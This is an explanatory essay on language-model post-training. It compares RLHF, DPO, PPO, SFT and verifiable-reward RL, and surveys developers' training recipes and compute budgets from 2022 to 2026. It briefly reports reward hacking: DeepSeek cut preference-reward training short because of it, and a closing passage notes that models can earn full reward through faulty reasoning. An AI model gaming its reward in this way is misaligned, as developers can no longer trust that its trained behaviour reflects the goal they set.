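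Nearly tripling the data for online training barely changed the win rate, which suggests that online training doesn't help just because extra pairs, even redundant ones, make training easier. Online training still helped when all the recorded summaries came from a single model, so its advantage probably doesn't depend on reward models making better use of varied data.

Reward models were more accurate on unfamiliar summaries than policies trained on the same choices. But they were also more accurate on ordinary held-out pairs, so the result doesn't explain why the same kind of network is easier to train as a reward model than as a policy.

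### Checking a route through a maze

Swamy and colleagues reply that checking an answer is often simpler than writing one. They mention learning to get through a maze. Suppose each prompt is a map and each answer is a route. To check a route, it is enough to confirm that it crosses no walls and ends at the exit. These two rules apply to every map, and a reward model might learn them from a modest number of choices between good and bad routes.

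Writing a route is harder, because the model has to choose the right turn at every junction. Its probability for the first turn must reflect where that turn leads, whereas a reward model scores the completed route. Under DPO, the model learns the turns from the recorded routes, which pass through only some of the junctions. With a reward model, it can try new routes and learn from their scores. The scores contain no new information about what people want, but working out what the two rules imply takes computation, as it did for AlphaZero with the rules of chess.

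A reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the language model, which suggests that checking summaries is fairly simple. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that online training would stop helping if checking were as hard as writing, and they tested this in two ways. Online training added at most about one point when the summaries had only two words, and nothing when the word-overlap score ROUGE-L replaced human preferences. A network can check the overlap only if it knows the human-written summary, and then it could simply write that summary.

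Both results fit the explanation, but they come from one kind of task and fairly small models. A two-word summary may also leave little room for any method to improve. The explanation implies that the gap should disappear with enough human data, but the gap stayed roughly constant over the amounts available, so this prediction remains untested.

If a whole summary counts as a single action, writing a two-word summary and writing a long one are both bandit problems, yet online training clearly helped only with the long one. The formal type of a problem therefore doesn't show whether RL will be useful for it.

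### DPO against PPO

By 2024 DPO and similar methods were getting the best results on academic benchmarks, while ChatGPT and Claude still relied on reward models and RL. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) found that PPO, when set up well, did better than DPO on tasks from dialogue to code generation. It found that normalizing the advantages, using large batches, and slowly updating the reference model all mattered, with the benefit of large batches clearest on code. PPO's poor record was therefore partly due to how hard it is to run, which is a fair reason for a small team to choose DPO.

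The same study uses an example with three possible answers, illustrated by the numbers below, to show how DPO can go wrong where PPO doesn't. Labelers have compared only two of the answers, A and B, and they preferred A.

| Answer | Reference model | Sensible policy | Bad policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, preferred | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| B, rejected | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| C, never compared | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.899 |

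DPO's loss depends on how much the policy has raised the probability of A relative to B, so the two policies have almost the same loss. The bad policy gives nearly all its probability to C, an answer that nobody judged. In online training, the model would soon write C most of the time, so the reward model would score it and the KL penalty would apply. This protects the model only if the reward model's score for C is reasonable.

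Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, prove that the two methods are equivalent only if RLHF's best policy gives the preferred answer the higher probability, a condition they say often fails in practice. Suppose the reference model writes a good answer 1% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time. If training changes these figures to 5% and 40%, DPO counts the pair as correctly ranked because the good answer has become more likely relative to the bad one, even though the model is still eight times as likely to write the bad answer.

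A team at Google DeepMind found in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could convincingly explain the gap. Offline training made models better at telling which of two answers was preferable but worse at writing answers, and online training did the reverse. The team concluded that sampling from the current model was essential. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how the samples help, since the reward model that labels them learned from the same offline data.

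Comparing PPO with DPO changes both the loss and the source of the answers. Later work separates the two. According to *Humanline* (2025), PPO performs about as well as offline DPO when trained on a fixed dataset. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) instead ran DPO on newly generated answers. This version beat offline DPO by a wide margin and GRPO by a little, on tasks both with and without checkable answers. Updating the model that generated the answers every few steps worked about as well as updating it at every step, but waiting 100 steps made training unstable on the tasks without checkable answers.

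The advantage of fresh samples isn't always large. *ARPO* (2025) trained agents to operate a computer and gave each method the same tasks and number of attempts. GRPO scored 26.0%, compared with 22.4% for DPO and 21.8% for rejection sampling. KTO, which learns from individual answers marked good or bad rather than pairs, scored 24.6%.

Theory doesn't predict one winner either. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* shows that RLHF, DPO or online DPO can perform best, depending on how well the reward model and the policy can represent what they have to learn. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that well-tuned PPO can match or beat DPO on difficult tasks.

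### What happens when the rules change

Preference experiments mostly test a model on the kind of task it trained on. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on changed versions of the training task. In one of its two tasks, a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Given 5, 4, 10 and 7, it could answer (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt gave these new values.

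The other task was to follow directions through city streets. The model gave compass directions such as "northeast" in training and had to use words such as "slightly left" in the test. Some versions of both tasks used pictures, so the researchers could also change the color of the cards or the city. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B briefly, then continued with either PPO or more SFT, using equal computation when they compared the two on changed rules. The table gives success rates on the changed tasks, except in the navigation rows with new direction words, which give success rates for single steps.

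| Change in the test | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Direction words, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Direction words, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card color | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| City | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

RL improved every score and SFT lowered every one. SFT's drop from 80.8% to 1.3% probably happened because the model kept writing directions like "northeast" when the prompt asked for left or right, not because it could no longer work out which way to go. That mistake alone would make nearly every step wrong.

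The RL training also differed from ordinary RLHF in that its rewards came from a program that checked the answers, and the model could see the program's response and try again. For the same computation, RL raised the score on changed card values by 6 points with ten checks per problem, but by only half a point with one. Without SFT first, the base model wrote rambling answers that the checker couldn't use, and RL failed every time. RL also couldn't fix a model that had already had far too much SFT.

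*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes SFT's poor generalization to the supervised data. If every training prompt states the same rule, a model can do well without reading it. With varied instructions and worked reasoning in the training examples, SFT matched or beat RL on puzzles and arithmetic, including harder versions than those in training. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) reports that filtering the supervised data narrows the gap for models that handle images. These results show that SFT can generalize, but RL still had an advantage in the original experiment because it did well despite training on a single rule.

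Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, followed the card game through the course of training. Scores on the changed rule rose early in SFT and then fell, while scores on the training rule kept rising. RL afterwards recovered much of the loss:

| Model | Best point during SFT | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

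RL recovered nearly all of Qwen's small loss and about three quarters of Llama's. Neither model ended up above its best score during SFT, so stopping SFT earlier would have generalized at least as well, though with lower scores on the training rule. Jin and colleagues conclude that RL mainly restores abilities that too much SFT had damaged. They also recovered 70% to 80% of the performance on changed rules without RL, by partly undoing the changes to the model's weights. This is good evidence about the card game, but it can't show that RL never teaches new abilities, since nobody expected this game to require them.

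### Matching the amount of data

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that the usual comparisons give RL far more data than SFT. In their experiments, RL sampled eight answers to each mathematics question, while SFT used one correct answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same questions with each method and tested it on twelve kinds of reasoning outside mathematics. RL raised its average score on these tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one answer per question did about as well as RL on mathematics but worse on the other tests.

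SFT on about 39,000 correct answers, as many as RL had found, closed most of the gap with RL. Training the model to imitate 98,000 incorrect answers as well closed the rest. A wrong answer can still contain many correct steps, and the larger datasets also included more of the less common ways of solving problems.

SFT generalized better when it used answers from the RL-trained copy of the model than when it used answers from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. With the larger datasets, SFT on a mixture of 90% answers from the RL-trained copy and 10% from Qwen3-14B generalized better than RL. But most of this mixture, like the examples for s1.1, came from a model trained with RL.

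Some of the differences may also come from the format of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the base model scored 9.2%, the RL-trained model scored 45.7%, and the model trained to imitate one Qwen3-14B answer per question scored 1.1%. Guessing would score about 10%, so 1.1% suggests that the imitating model often failed to answer in a format the test software could read.

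### Why RL makes models forget less

Training a model on one task can damage its other abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. They tried dozens of settings for both SFT and GRPO and compared the best trade-offs each reached between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. As RL improved the new skill, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by losing more on the unrelated tests, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

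The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence on the new task. To study this cheaply, they trained a small network to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the right kind. Suppose the picture shows a 4, and the network starts with these probabilities (the numbers are illustrative):

| Digit named | Start | After ideal RL | After SFT on the label "0" |
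|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

Both trained networks always name an even digit. RL removes the wrong answer and proportionally raises the probabilities of the right answers the network already gave. SFT moves all the probability to whichever digit the labels use. The KL divergence from the starting network, measured as in RLHF's KL penalty, is 0.36 after RL and 4.6 after SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that policy gradient training ends at the correct policy closest to the starting one, even without a KL penalty.

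The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models. The researchers also calculated the labels that would change the small network as little as possible. When they used these labels for SFT, the network forgot less than it did under RL. Supervised learning can therefore preserve old abilities if it has the right targets, but nobody can calculate those for a real language model.

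In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each cell shows the gain on the trained task, in percentage points, followed by the average loss on other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Trained task | SFT on a larger model's answers | REINFORCE | GRPO |
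|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

SFT improved instruction following more than RL did, but it also caused much more forgetting. Lowering SFT's learning rate reduced both the forgetting and the improvement. The KL penalty explains little of why RL caused less forgetting, because removing it from GRPO usually did not increase forgetting.

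Chen and colleagues found cases in which the KL divergence did not predict forgetting, so that rule may not be general. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the damage from SFT also depends on how well the model that generated the training examples suits the model being trained. Its supervised examples came from a Qwen model, and they caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model. The Qwen model trained with SFT also beat the RL-trained models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

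### Fresh samples, wrong answers and rewards

RL differs from SFT in several ways at once. Shenfeld and colleagues separated two of them by training on science questions with four methods:

| Method | Fresh answers from the model | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Less |
| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | Yes | No | Less |
| SimPO, a relative of DPO | No | Yes | More |
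| SFT | No | No | More |

When Chen and colleagues used SFT on the model's own correct answers, generating new answers once per pass through the data was enough to prevent most of the forgetting, even without training on wrong answers. It was not enough to use correct answers that the starting model had generated once, before training.

GRPO and REINFORCE both caused almost no forgetting, but GRPO gained 60 points on the new task, Countdown, while REINFORCE gained less than 8. Only GRPO learned from wrong answers, but the two methods also scale their updates differently, so this comparison can't show how much the wrong answers contributed.

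On-policy distillation trains a model on its own fresh answers without using a reward. The model being trained, called the student, writes an answer, and a stronger model, called the teacher, gives its probabilities for the next token at each point. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This is imitation, but on text that the student wrote, so the student gets corrections in situations that its own mistakes have led to, unlike the kart-racing network that fell off the track.

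That explanation may matter less for language models than it sounds. *Towards Understanding the Benefits of Online Imitation Learning* found that when a student could represent the teacher's policy, offline imitation, which trains on a fixed set of answers, matched the teacher on Countdown and on reasoning tasks. Offline imitation has a provable disadvantage when the student can't represent that policy, as might happen when the student is much smaller. Distillation also needs a teacher that is already good at the task, whereas training with a reward can teach a model to do something no available model does well.

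Methods like this make it hard to draw a single line between SFT and RL. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) organizes the field partly by where the training answers come from. Another survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes a rapid shift towards training that combines the two.

It is therefore reasonable to call RLHF just supervised learning when describing its loss, since online DPO uses a classification-style loss and does about as well as GRPO. But the description is misleading if it suggests that a fixed set of human choices would train an equally good model. In the summarization experiments, both models used the same loss and the same human choices, yet the one trained on its own newly scored answers did better by at least 10 points. The evidence on generalization and forgetting is less direct,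 because those experiments mostly used rewards for answers that could be checked for correctness. A learned reward might preserve old abilities just as well, but it can also score answers incorrectly.

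## What developers' published training recipes show, 2022 to 2026

Most controlled comparisons of RL with supervised fine-tuning use small models and narrow tasks. Developers' technical reports show what they chose when they had to pay to train full-sized models. Many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, stopped using PPO in 2023 and 2024. They returned to RL on a much larger scale once they had rewards that software could check. Most kept training on preferences throughout, though AI models gradually replaced people as the source of more of the feedback.

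### What a technical report can leave out

A technical report normally describes the developer's final recipe and seldom explains whether a missing method failed, cost too much or was never properly tried. The most detailed reports also come from developers of open models, while OpenAI has said little about how it trained its reasoning models.

Published figures for computation can also leave out some of the work. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2,664,000 GPU hours for pretraining V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and only 5,000, or 0.2% as much, for post-training, which is all the training after that. But DeepSeek also copied reasoning ability into V3 from its R1 series of models, and the 5,000 hours don't seem to include training those. Trial runs can also go uncounted. *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, says its developers ran each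 post-training stage several times to find good settings, partly because the theory of RL is less developed. They also used a lot of computation to test the results.

Even without supervised fine-tuning, a base model has already imitated an assistant to some extent if its pretraining data included many of an assistant's answers. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books, but *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

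### Llama 2 and the case for RLHF

Meta's *Llama 2* (July 2023), published two months after LIMA, cites it and reports a similar finding about supervised data. Meta got better results when it replaced millions of examples from other sources with fewer, better ones of its own, and it stopped collecting them at 27,540. When the researchers compared 180 human-written answers with the fine-tuned model's, the model's were often about as good. They concluded that labelers should spend more time comparing answers, and collected over 1.4 million comparisons.

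Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict. The helpfulness model scored the preferred answer higher in only 63% of held-out helpfulness pairs, but in 81% of the pairs where labelers had a strong preference. Meta collected new comparisons every week. Before each new round of training, labelers compared answers from the latest chat models, so the reward models were trained on the kind of text they had to score.

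Meta trained five successive RLHF versions. Up to the fourth, it used only rejection sampling, in which the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated several answers to each prompt and Meta fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring one. Meta also fine-tuned the smaller models on the largest one's answers. The third version, trained only on samples from the second, got worse at writing rhyming poems, and Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data.

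Meta then added PPO on top of rejection sampling. It ran PPO for 200 to 400 iterations, or 18 to 37 hours for the largest model at 330 seconds per iteration. *Llama 2* calls both methods RL algorithms, although rejection sampling uses the same loss as SFT.

Many of the researchers at first preferred supervised examples and saw RL as unstable and "somewhat shadowy". By the end they called it "highly effective, particularly given its cost and time effectiveness". They gave the usual reasons, that a model trained to imitate labelers copies the careless ones too and that people can judge answers they couldn't have written.

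*Llama 2* credits RLHF with the "superior writing abilities" of language models in general, which is more than its evidence supports. Answers improved from version to version, and in human tests the largest chat model beat ChatGPT on 36% of prompts and tied on another 31.5%. But these results don't show what the same labelers could have achieved by writing more examples, and neither do the InstructGPT experiments.

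### How open models dropped PPO

Few developers could afford a million human comparisons. *Zephyr* (2023), published three months after Llama 2, used preferences from AI models instead. Its developers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open base model, on conversations and then ran DPO on a fixed set of these preferences, without PPO or rejection sampling.

Zephyr beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. But GPT-4 graded the test, and Zephyr's developers warn that GPT-4 favors models distilled from it and long answers that may be wrong. The two chat models were also built on different base models, so the result can't show whether DPO is better than PPO. It did show that a small team could build a popular kind of chatbot cheaply.

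In the talk *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) describes 2024 as the year when DPO dominated open models. Lambert used DPO to build Zephyr and several later models, and says it is far simpler and cheaper than RLHF with PPO and gives, as a rule of thumb, about 80% or more of the final performance. Lambert adds that people came to see RLHF as one tool among several, and possibly one they didn't need.

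Meta's switch from PPO to DPO is more informative than Zephyr's use of DPO, because Meta had the resources to run PPO and had already made it work. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training. In each round, people compared answers from recent models, and Meta trained a reward model on the comparisons. Meta then used rejection sampling, with 10 to 30 answers per prompt, and finally DPO. It also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. Meta doesn't say how hard it tried to tune PPO.

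Meta's DPO, repeated over multiple rounds, was also better than the one-off version that did badly in controlled experiments. Meta mostly used the newest comparisons, between answers from the best models of the previous rounds, so the data stayed fairly close to what the current model would write. Meta had dropped the policy gradient step but kept human preferences, a reward model and new samples in every round.

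Meta found that training the largest Llama 3 model on its own answers about code didn't help and could even make it worse. It therefore had software check each solution's syntax and run tests on it, then asked the model to fix whatever failed. Only solutions that passed every check went into the fine-tuning data. This produced about a million coding dialogues, and in about a fifth of them the model's first solution had been wrong. Using the same checks as a reward, rather than to choose examples, would have been a fairly small change.

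### Tulu 3, o1 and checkable rewards

The Allen Institute for AI took that step in *Tulu 3* (2024), which, according to Lambert, gave reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) its name. The recipe began with instruction tuning on about a million examples, followed by DPO on about a million preference pairs and then RL on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers.

*Tulu 3* is unusually open about what failed. Before settling on this recipe, its developers tried online DPO for mathematics, with a learned reward model scoring the model's new answers. After 200,000 attempts, the model improved little or not at all on grade-school problems and got worse on a harder test. They also tried rejection sampling, but the gains were too small to justify the computation. Fresh samples had helped in the summarization experiments but weren't enough here. The learned reward may have been the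 problem, though the developers also suspected their sampling methods.

OpenAI had announced its reasoning model o1 two months earlier, in September 2024. Lambert thinks people paid too little attention to one chart in the announcement, which showed performance rising by about the same number of points with each doubling of the computation used for RL. That gave other developers a reason to spend much more on RL, even though they didn't know OpenAI's recipe.

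In his early 2025 Interconnects talk, *An unexpected RL Renaissance*, Lambert called RLHF "necessary, but not sufficient for ChatGPT" and predicted that the new kind of RL would matter far more. He also noted that RLVR works on older models and asked why so few people had tried it before. RLVR spread so quickly this time partly because good, free software for RLHF already existed, and developers could reuse it with a different reward.

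### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned without fine-tuning

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to its V3 base model, which makes it the clearest published test of RL without supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suspected that human-written solutions would limit what the model tried, partly because people tend to leave out the steps where they check their work.

The prompt used a short template with an instruction to reason first and then answer. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy, meaning a correct final answer or code that passed its tests, and to format, meaning the reasoning and the answer were in the right places. At each step of GRPO, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

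DeepSeek used a small KL penalty and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training every 400 steps. Unlike InstructGPT's penalty, which tied the model to a fixed starting point, this one slowed the model's movement away from the base model but didn't limit how far the rewards could move it over the whole run.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, the American mathematics competition also used to test s1, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised it to 86.7%. V3's pretraining data ran to July 2024, so it could have included discussions of those problems. But memorized answers can't explain why R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a Chinese competition held after that date, compared with 43.2% for the ordinary V3 chat model.

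The model's reasoning grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training and became frequent only after about step 8,000. DeepSeek treats this as a sign that the model was learning to reconsider its work. But DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and both scores and answer lengths jumped at that point, so the higher limit may explain some of the change.

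The base model had already been trained on a lot of mathematics and code with the reasoning written out. DeepSeek thinks this is why the model could produce plausible solutions for RL to find and reinforce. That fits Karpathy's explanation of why his early agent for web pages failed.

### Why DeepSeek brought supervised fine-tuning back

R1-Zero made a poor assistant because its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and because it was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore trained R1, the model it intended for users, in four stages.

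DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style. Then it ran RL with the same kind of rewards as before, plus one for the share of words in the right language. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but the company kept it because people found the output easier to read. Next, it sampled solutions from the resulting model, kept about 600,000 good ones, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model again on all of them. Finally, it ran a second round of RL.

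| Model | AIME 2024 | Chinese competition (CNMO 2024) | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after first fine-tuning | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 after first RL stage | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 after second fine-tuning | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, final | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

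The first stage of supervised training produced a model that followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but was far worse at mathematics. RL then recovered most of the loss on AIME, but even the final model scored below R1-Zero on the Chinese competition and on a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.8%). DeepSeek could therefore get strong reasoning without supervised fine-tuning. It needed fine-tuning, or at least found it convenient, to make the model readable and broadly useful, and gave up some reasoning performance in exchange.

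The last stage raised the score on general requests by 25 points. It ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400, because longer training with them led to reward hacking. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on V3's judgments rather than human comparisons. V3 judged each pair of answers four times, in random order, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner.

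AlpacaEval also relies on an AI judge, so some of the 25 points may reflect tastes that AI judges share. Training also added general instruction prompts in the last 400 steps and kept the other rewards throughout. The whole stage clearly improved R1's scores on these tests, but the scores can't show how much of the improvement came from the preference reward.

### How much computation developers spend on RL

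R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU hours to train, 3.8% of what DeepSeek had used to pretrain V3. In 2022, RLHF for InstructGPT had used 1.6% as much computation as pretraining GPT-3. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the first is based on GPU hours and the second on operations, but RL's share had only roughly doubled. R1 itself took another 41,000 GPU hours, and preparing its supervised data took 5,000, which brings the total for both models to 5.5% of V3's pretraining.

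The computation used for RL grew faster after that. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) cites OpenAI for a more than tenfold increase from o1 to o3, and Elon Musk's xAI for a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Neither ratio gives RL's share of the total, because a tenfold increase could start from almost nothing.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts the cost of all post-training, not just RL, at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. DeepSeek argues that open models had fallen behind closed ones partly because their developers spent too little on post-training. An extended version of Olmo 3, from another developer, allows a rough comparison. According to Lambert, its RL run took about 28 days on 224 GPUs, or about 150,000 GPU hours. That is about a tenth of the 1.4 million GPU hours implied by the published cost of training the original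 model. The extended version's scores were still rising when the team had to stop.

The highest figures come from Cursor, which makes a code editor. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (out by March 2026) describes using 20 times as much RL as for the previous version, on the same pretrained model. Post-training took more computation than the base model's pretraining. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's own training at 85% of the total. That share covers more than RL. According to Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor first continued pretraining an open model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, on data with a lot of code, and Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi model.

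Cursor's models also have a narrow purpose. A company that gets its base model from someone else and wants it for one kind of work has more reason to concentrate on RL than a company that builds a general model from scratch, so we can't assume that OpenAI or Google divides its computation in the same way.

| Model | SFT | Preference training | RL method | Source of RL reward | Computation relative to pretraining |
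|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 13,000 prompts | Within RL | PPO | Human rankings | RLHF: 1.6% |
| Llama 2 Chat, July 2023 | 27,540 examples | Within RL | Rejection sampling, then PPO | Human comparisons | Not stated |
| Zephyr, October 2023 | Yes | DPO on AI feedback | None | None | Not stated |
| Llama 3, July 2024 | Mostly model-written | DPO on human comparisons | Rejection sampling only | Human comparisons | Not stated |
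| o1, September 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Large-scale RL | Not stated | Not stated |
| Tulu 3, November 2024 | About 1 million examples | DPO | RLVR | Checkable answers | Not stated |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, January 2025 | None | None | GRPO | Checks on answers and format | RL: 3.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | About 800,000 examples | Within the last RL stage | GRPO | Checks, then also AI preferences and safety labels | 5.5%, including R1-Zero |
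| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | Answers from RL-trained models | Within RL | GRPO | Checks and written criteria | Post-training: over 10% |
| Composer 1.5, by March 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Large-scale RL | Not stated | Post-training: over 100% |

Developers were slow to spend this much partly because nobody could predict what they would get for it. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU hours to find out, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They found that the success rate on held-out problems, $R_C$, follows an S-shaped curve as the computation $C$ increases:

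$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting success rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 4,000 hours and $B$ is 1. It reaches 40% after 4,000 hours, 52% after 16,000 and about 58% after 64,000. The first quadrupling of computation adds 12 points and the second adds less than 6.

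In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. This is a big change from the erratic runs that Irpan complained about in 2018. Khatri and colleagues also found that many popular refinements to GRPO-style training affect how fast a model approaches its ceiling but hardly change the ceiling. However, using a more precise number format in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

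The steady gains on OpenAI's chart are compatible with this curve, because the middle of an S looks almost straight. But the formula holds for a fixed model and set of problems, so a developer who keeps spending more on RL eventually needs harder problems or a bigger model. DeepSeek generated over 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for V3.2. Rush reports that better pretraining also improved Composer 2's results after RL.

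*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tried to work out the best way to divide a training budget between pretraining and RL. It fitted a formula to small training runs and used it to simulate larger budgets. The best share for RL rose as the total budget grew, while the best amount of pretraining text for a given pretraining budget stayed close to the usual rule. This agrees with what developers have been doing, but the largest simulated budget was about 300 times smaller than GPT-3's, so applying the result to the models in the table is a large extrapolation.

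### What became of human preferences

Developers added RLVR without dropping preference training. In a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) quoted, Karpathy called RLVR the "de facto new major stage to add to this mix". He had expressed doubts in 2024, but in this review he described models that had developed problem-solving strategies by training against automatic checks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists RLHF and RLVR as separate methods in current use.

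The way developers combine them has changed. InstructGPT had one reward model for everything. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek first trained specialist models with RL in six areas, such as mathematics and web search, then used their answers to train a single model. That model did slightly worse than the specialists until more RL closed the gap.

DeepSeek then trained it on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together in one RL stage, because training on them one after another tends to cause forgetting. DeepSeek used rule-based rewards where it could. For general requests, a model graded each answer against a list of criteria written for that prompt.

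Grading against written criteria resembles constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model compares answers according to written principles, and developers train on its choices. People write the principles but no longer judge each pair of answers. Lambert says much of the feedback in what people still call RLHF now comes from AI. On this account, training on human preferences continues, but it is changing slowly and gets much less attention than RL for agents.

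Human signals have also returned in another form. Cursor releases new versions of Composer to its users and trains the model with RL on what happens in real use, so nobody has to compare two answers. Because the model keeps getting new information from people, Panchenko's objection that nothing new enters RLHF while the policy is training doesn't apply. But the reward is harder to interpret, since a user may accept a change to a program without noticing that it is wrong.

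### Whether developers showed that RLHF was dispensable

If RLHF means PPO with a learned reward model, developers showed that they could do without it for a while. Llama 3 is the best evidence, because Meta had praised PPO a year earlier and then preferred DPO for using less compute and giving better results. Lambert estimated that the simpler substitute gave 80% of the performance with much less trouble, which was good enough for most purposes, though PPO may still have added something.

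If RLHF means any learning from preferences, the recipes suggest that developers still need it. Llama 3 used human comparisons in every round. Zephyr used AI models' preferences instead, which an open developer can do only because someone else has already trained models that judge well. R1-Zero is the only model in the table known to have had no preference training, and DeepSeek didn't consider it fit for general use. But R1-Zero also had no supervised fine-tuning, which alone doubled its score on general requests, and this weakens the evidence that preference training is necessary. None of these reports includes the obvious comparison, which is R1's full training without the preference rewards.

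The timing also suggests why developers had left RL. They came back when the reward changed, without waiting for a better algorithm. GRPO is a simplified relative of PPO, and the Allen Institute for AI kept DPO for preferences even after it added RL for checkable answers. With a learned reward model, extra training soon stopped helping, so developers had little reason to take on the extra work PPO requires. Automatic checks let them train for thousands of steps and still see improvement, which justified that work.

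## Whether training on checkable answers is real reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces RLHF's learned reward with automatic checks but keeps most of the rest of the method. The model still answers prompts from a fixed set, and a policy gradient method still adjusts the probabilities of its tokens. Comparing the two therefore shows which objections to RLHF are about the learned reward and which are about the rest of the method.

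Karpathy's 2024 complaint was about the reward in RLHF, and most of it doesn't apply to training on checkable answers. A check on a final answer stays accurate however strange the model's writing becomes, so DeepSeek could train R1-Zero for thousands of steps. But the check doesn't fully capture the true goal. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning and earn the full reward, whereas every legal move in Go is valid.

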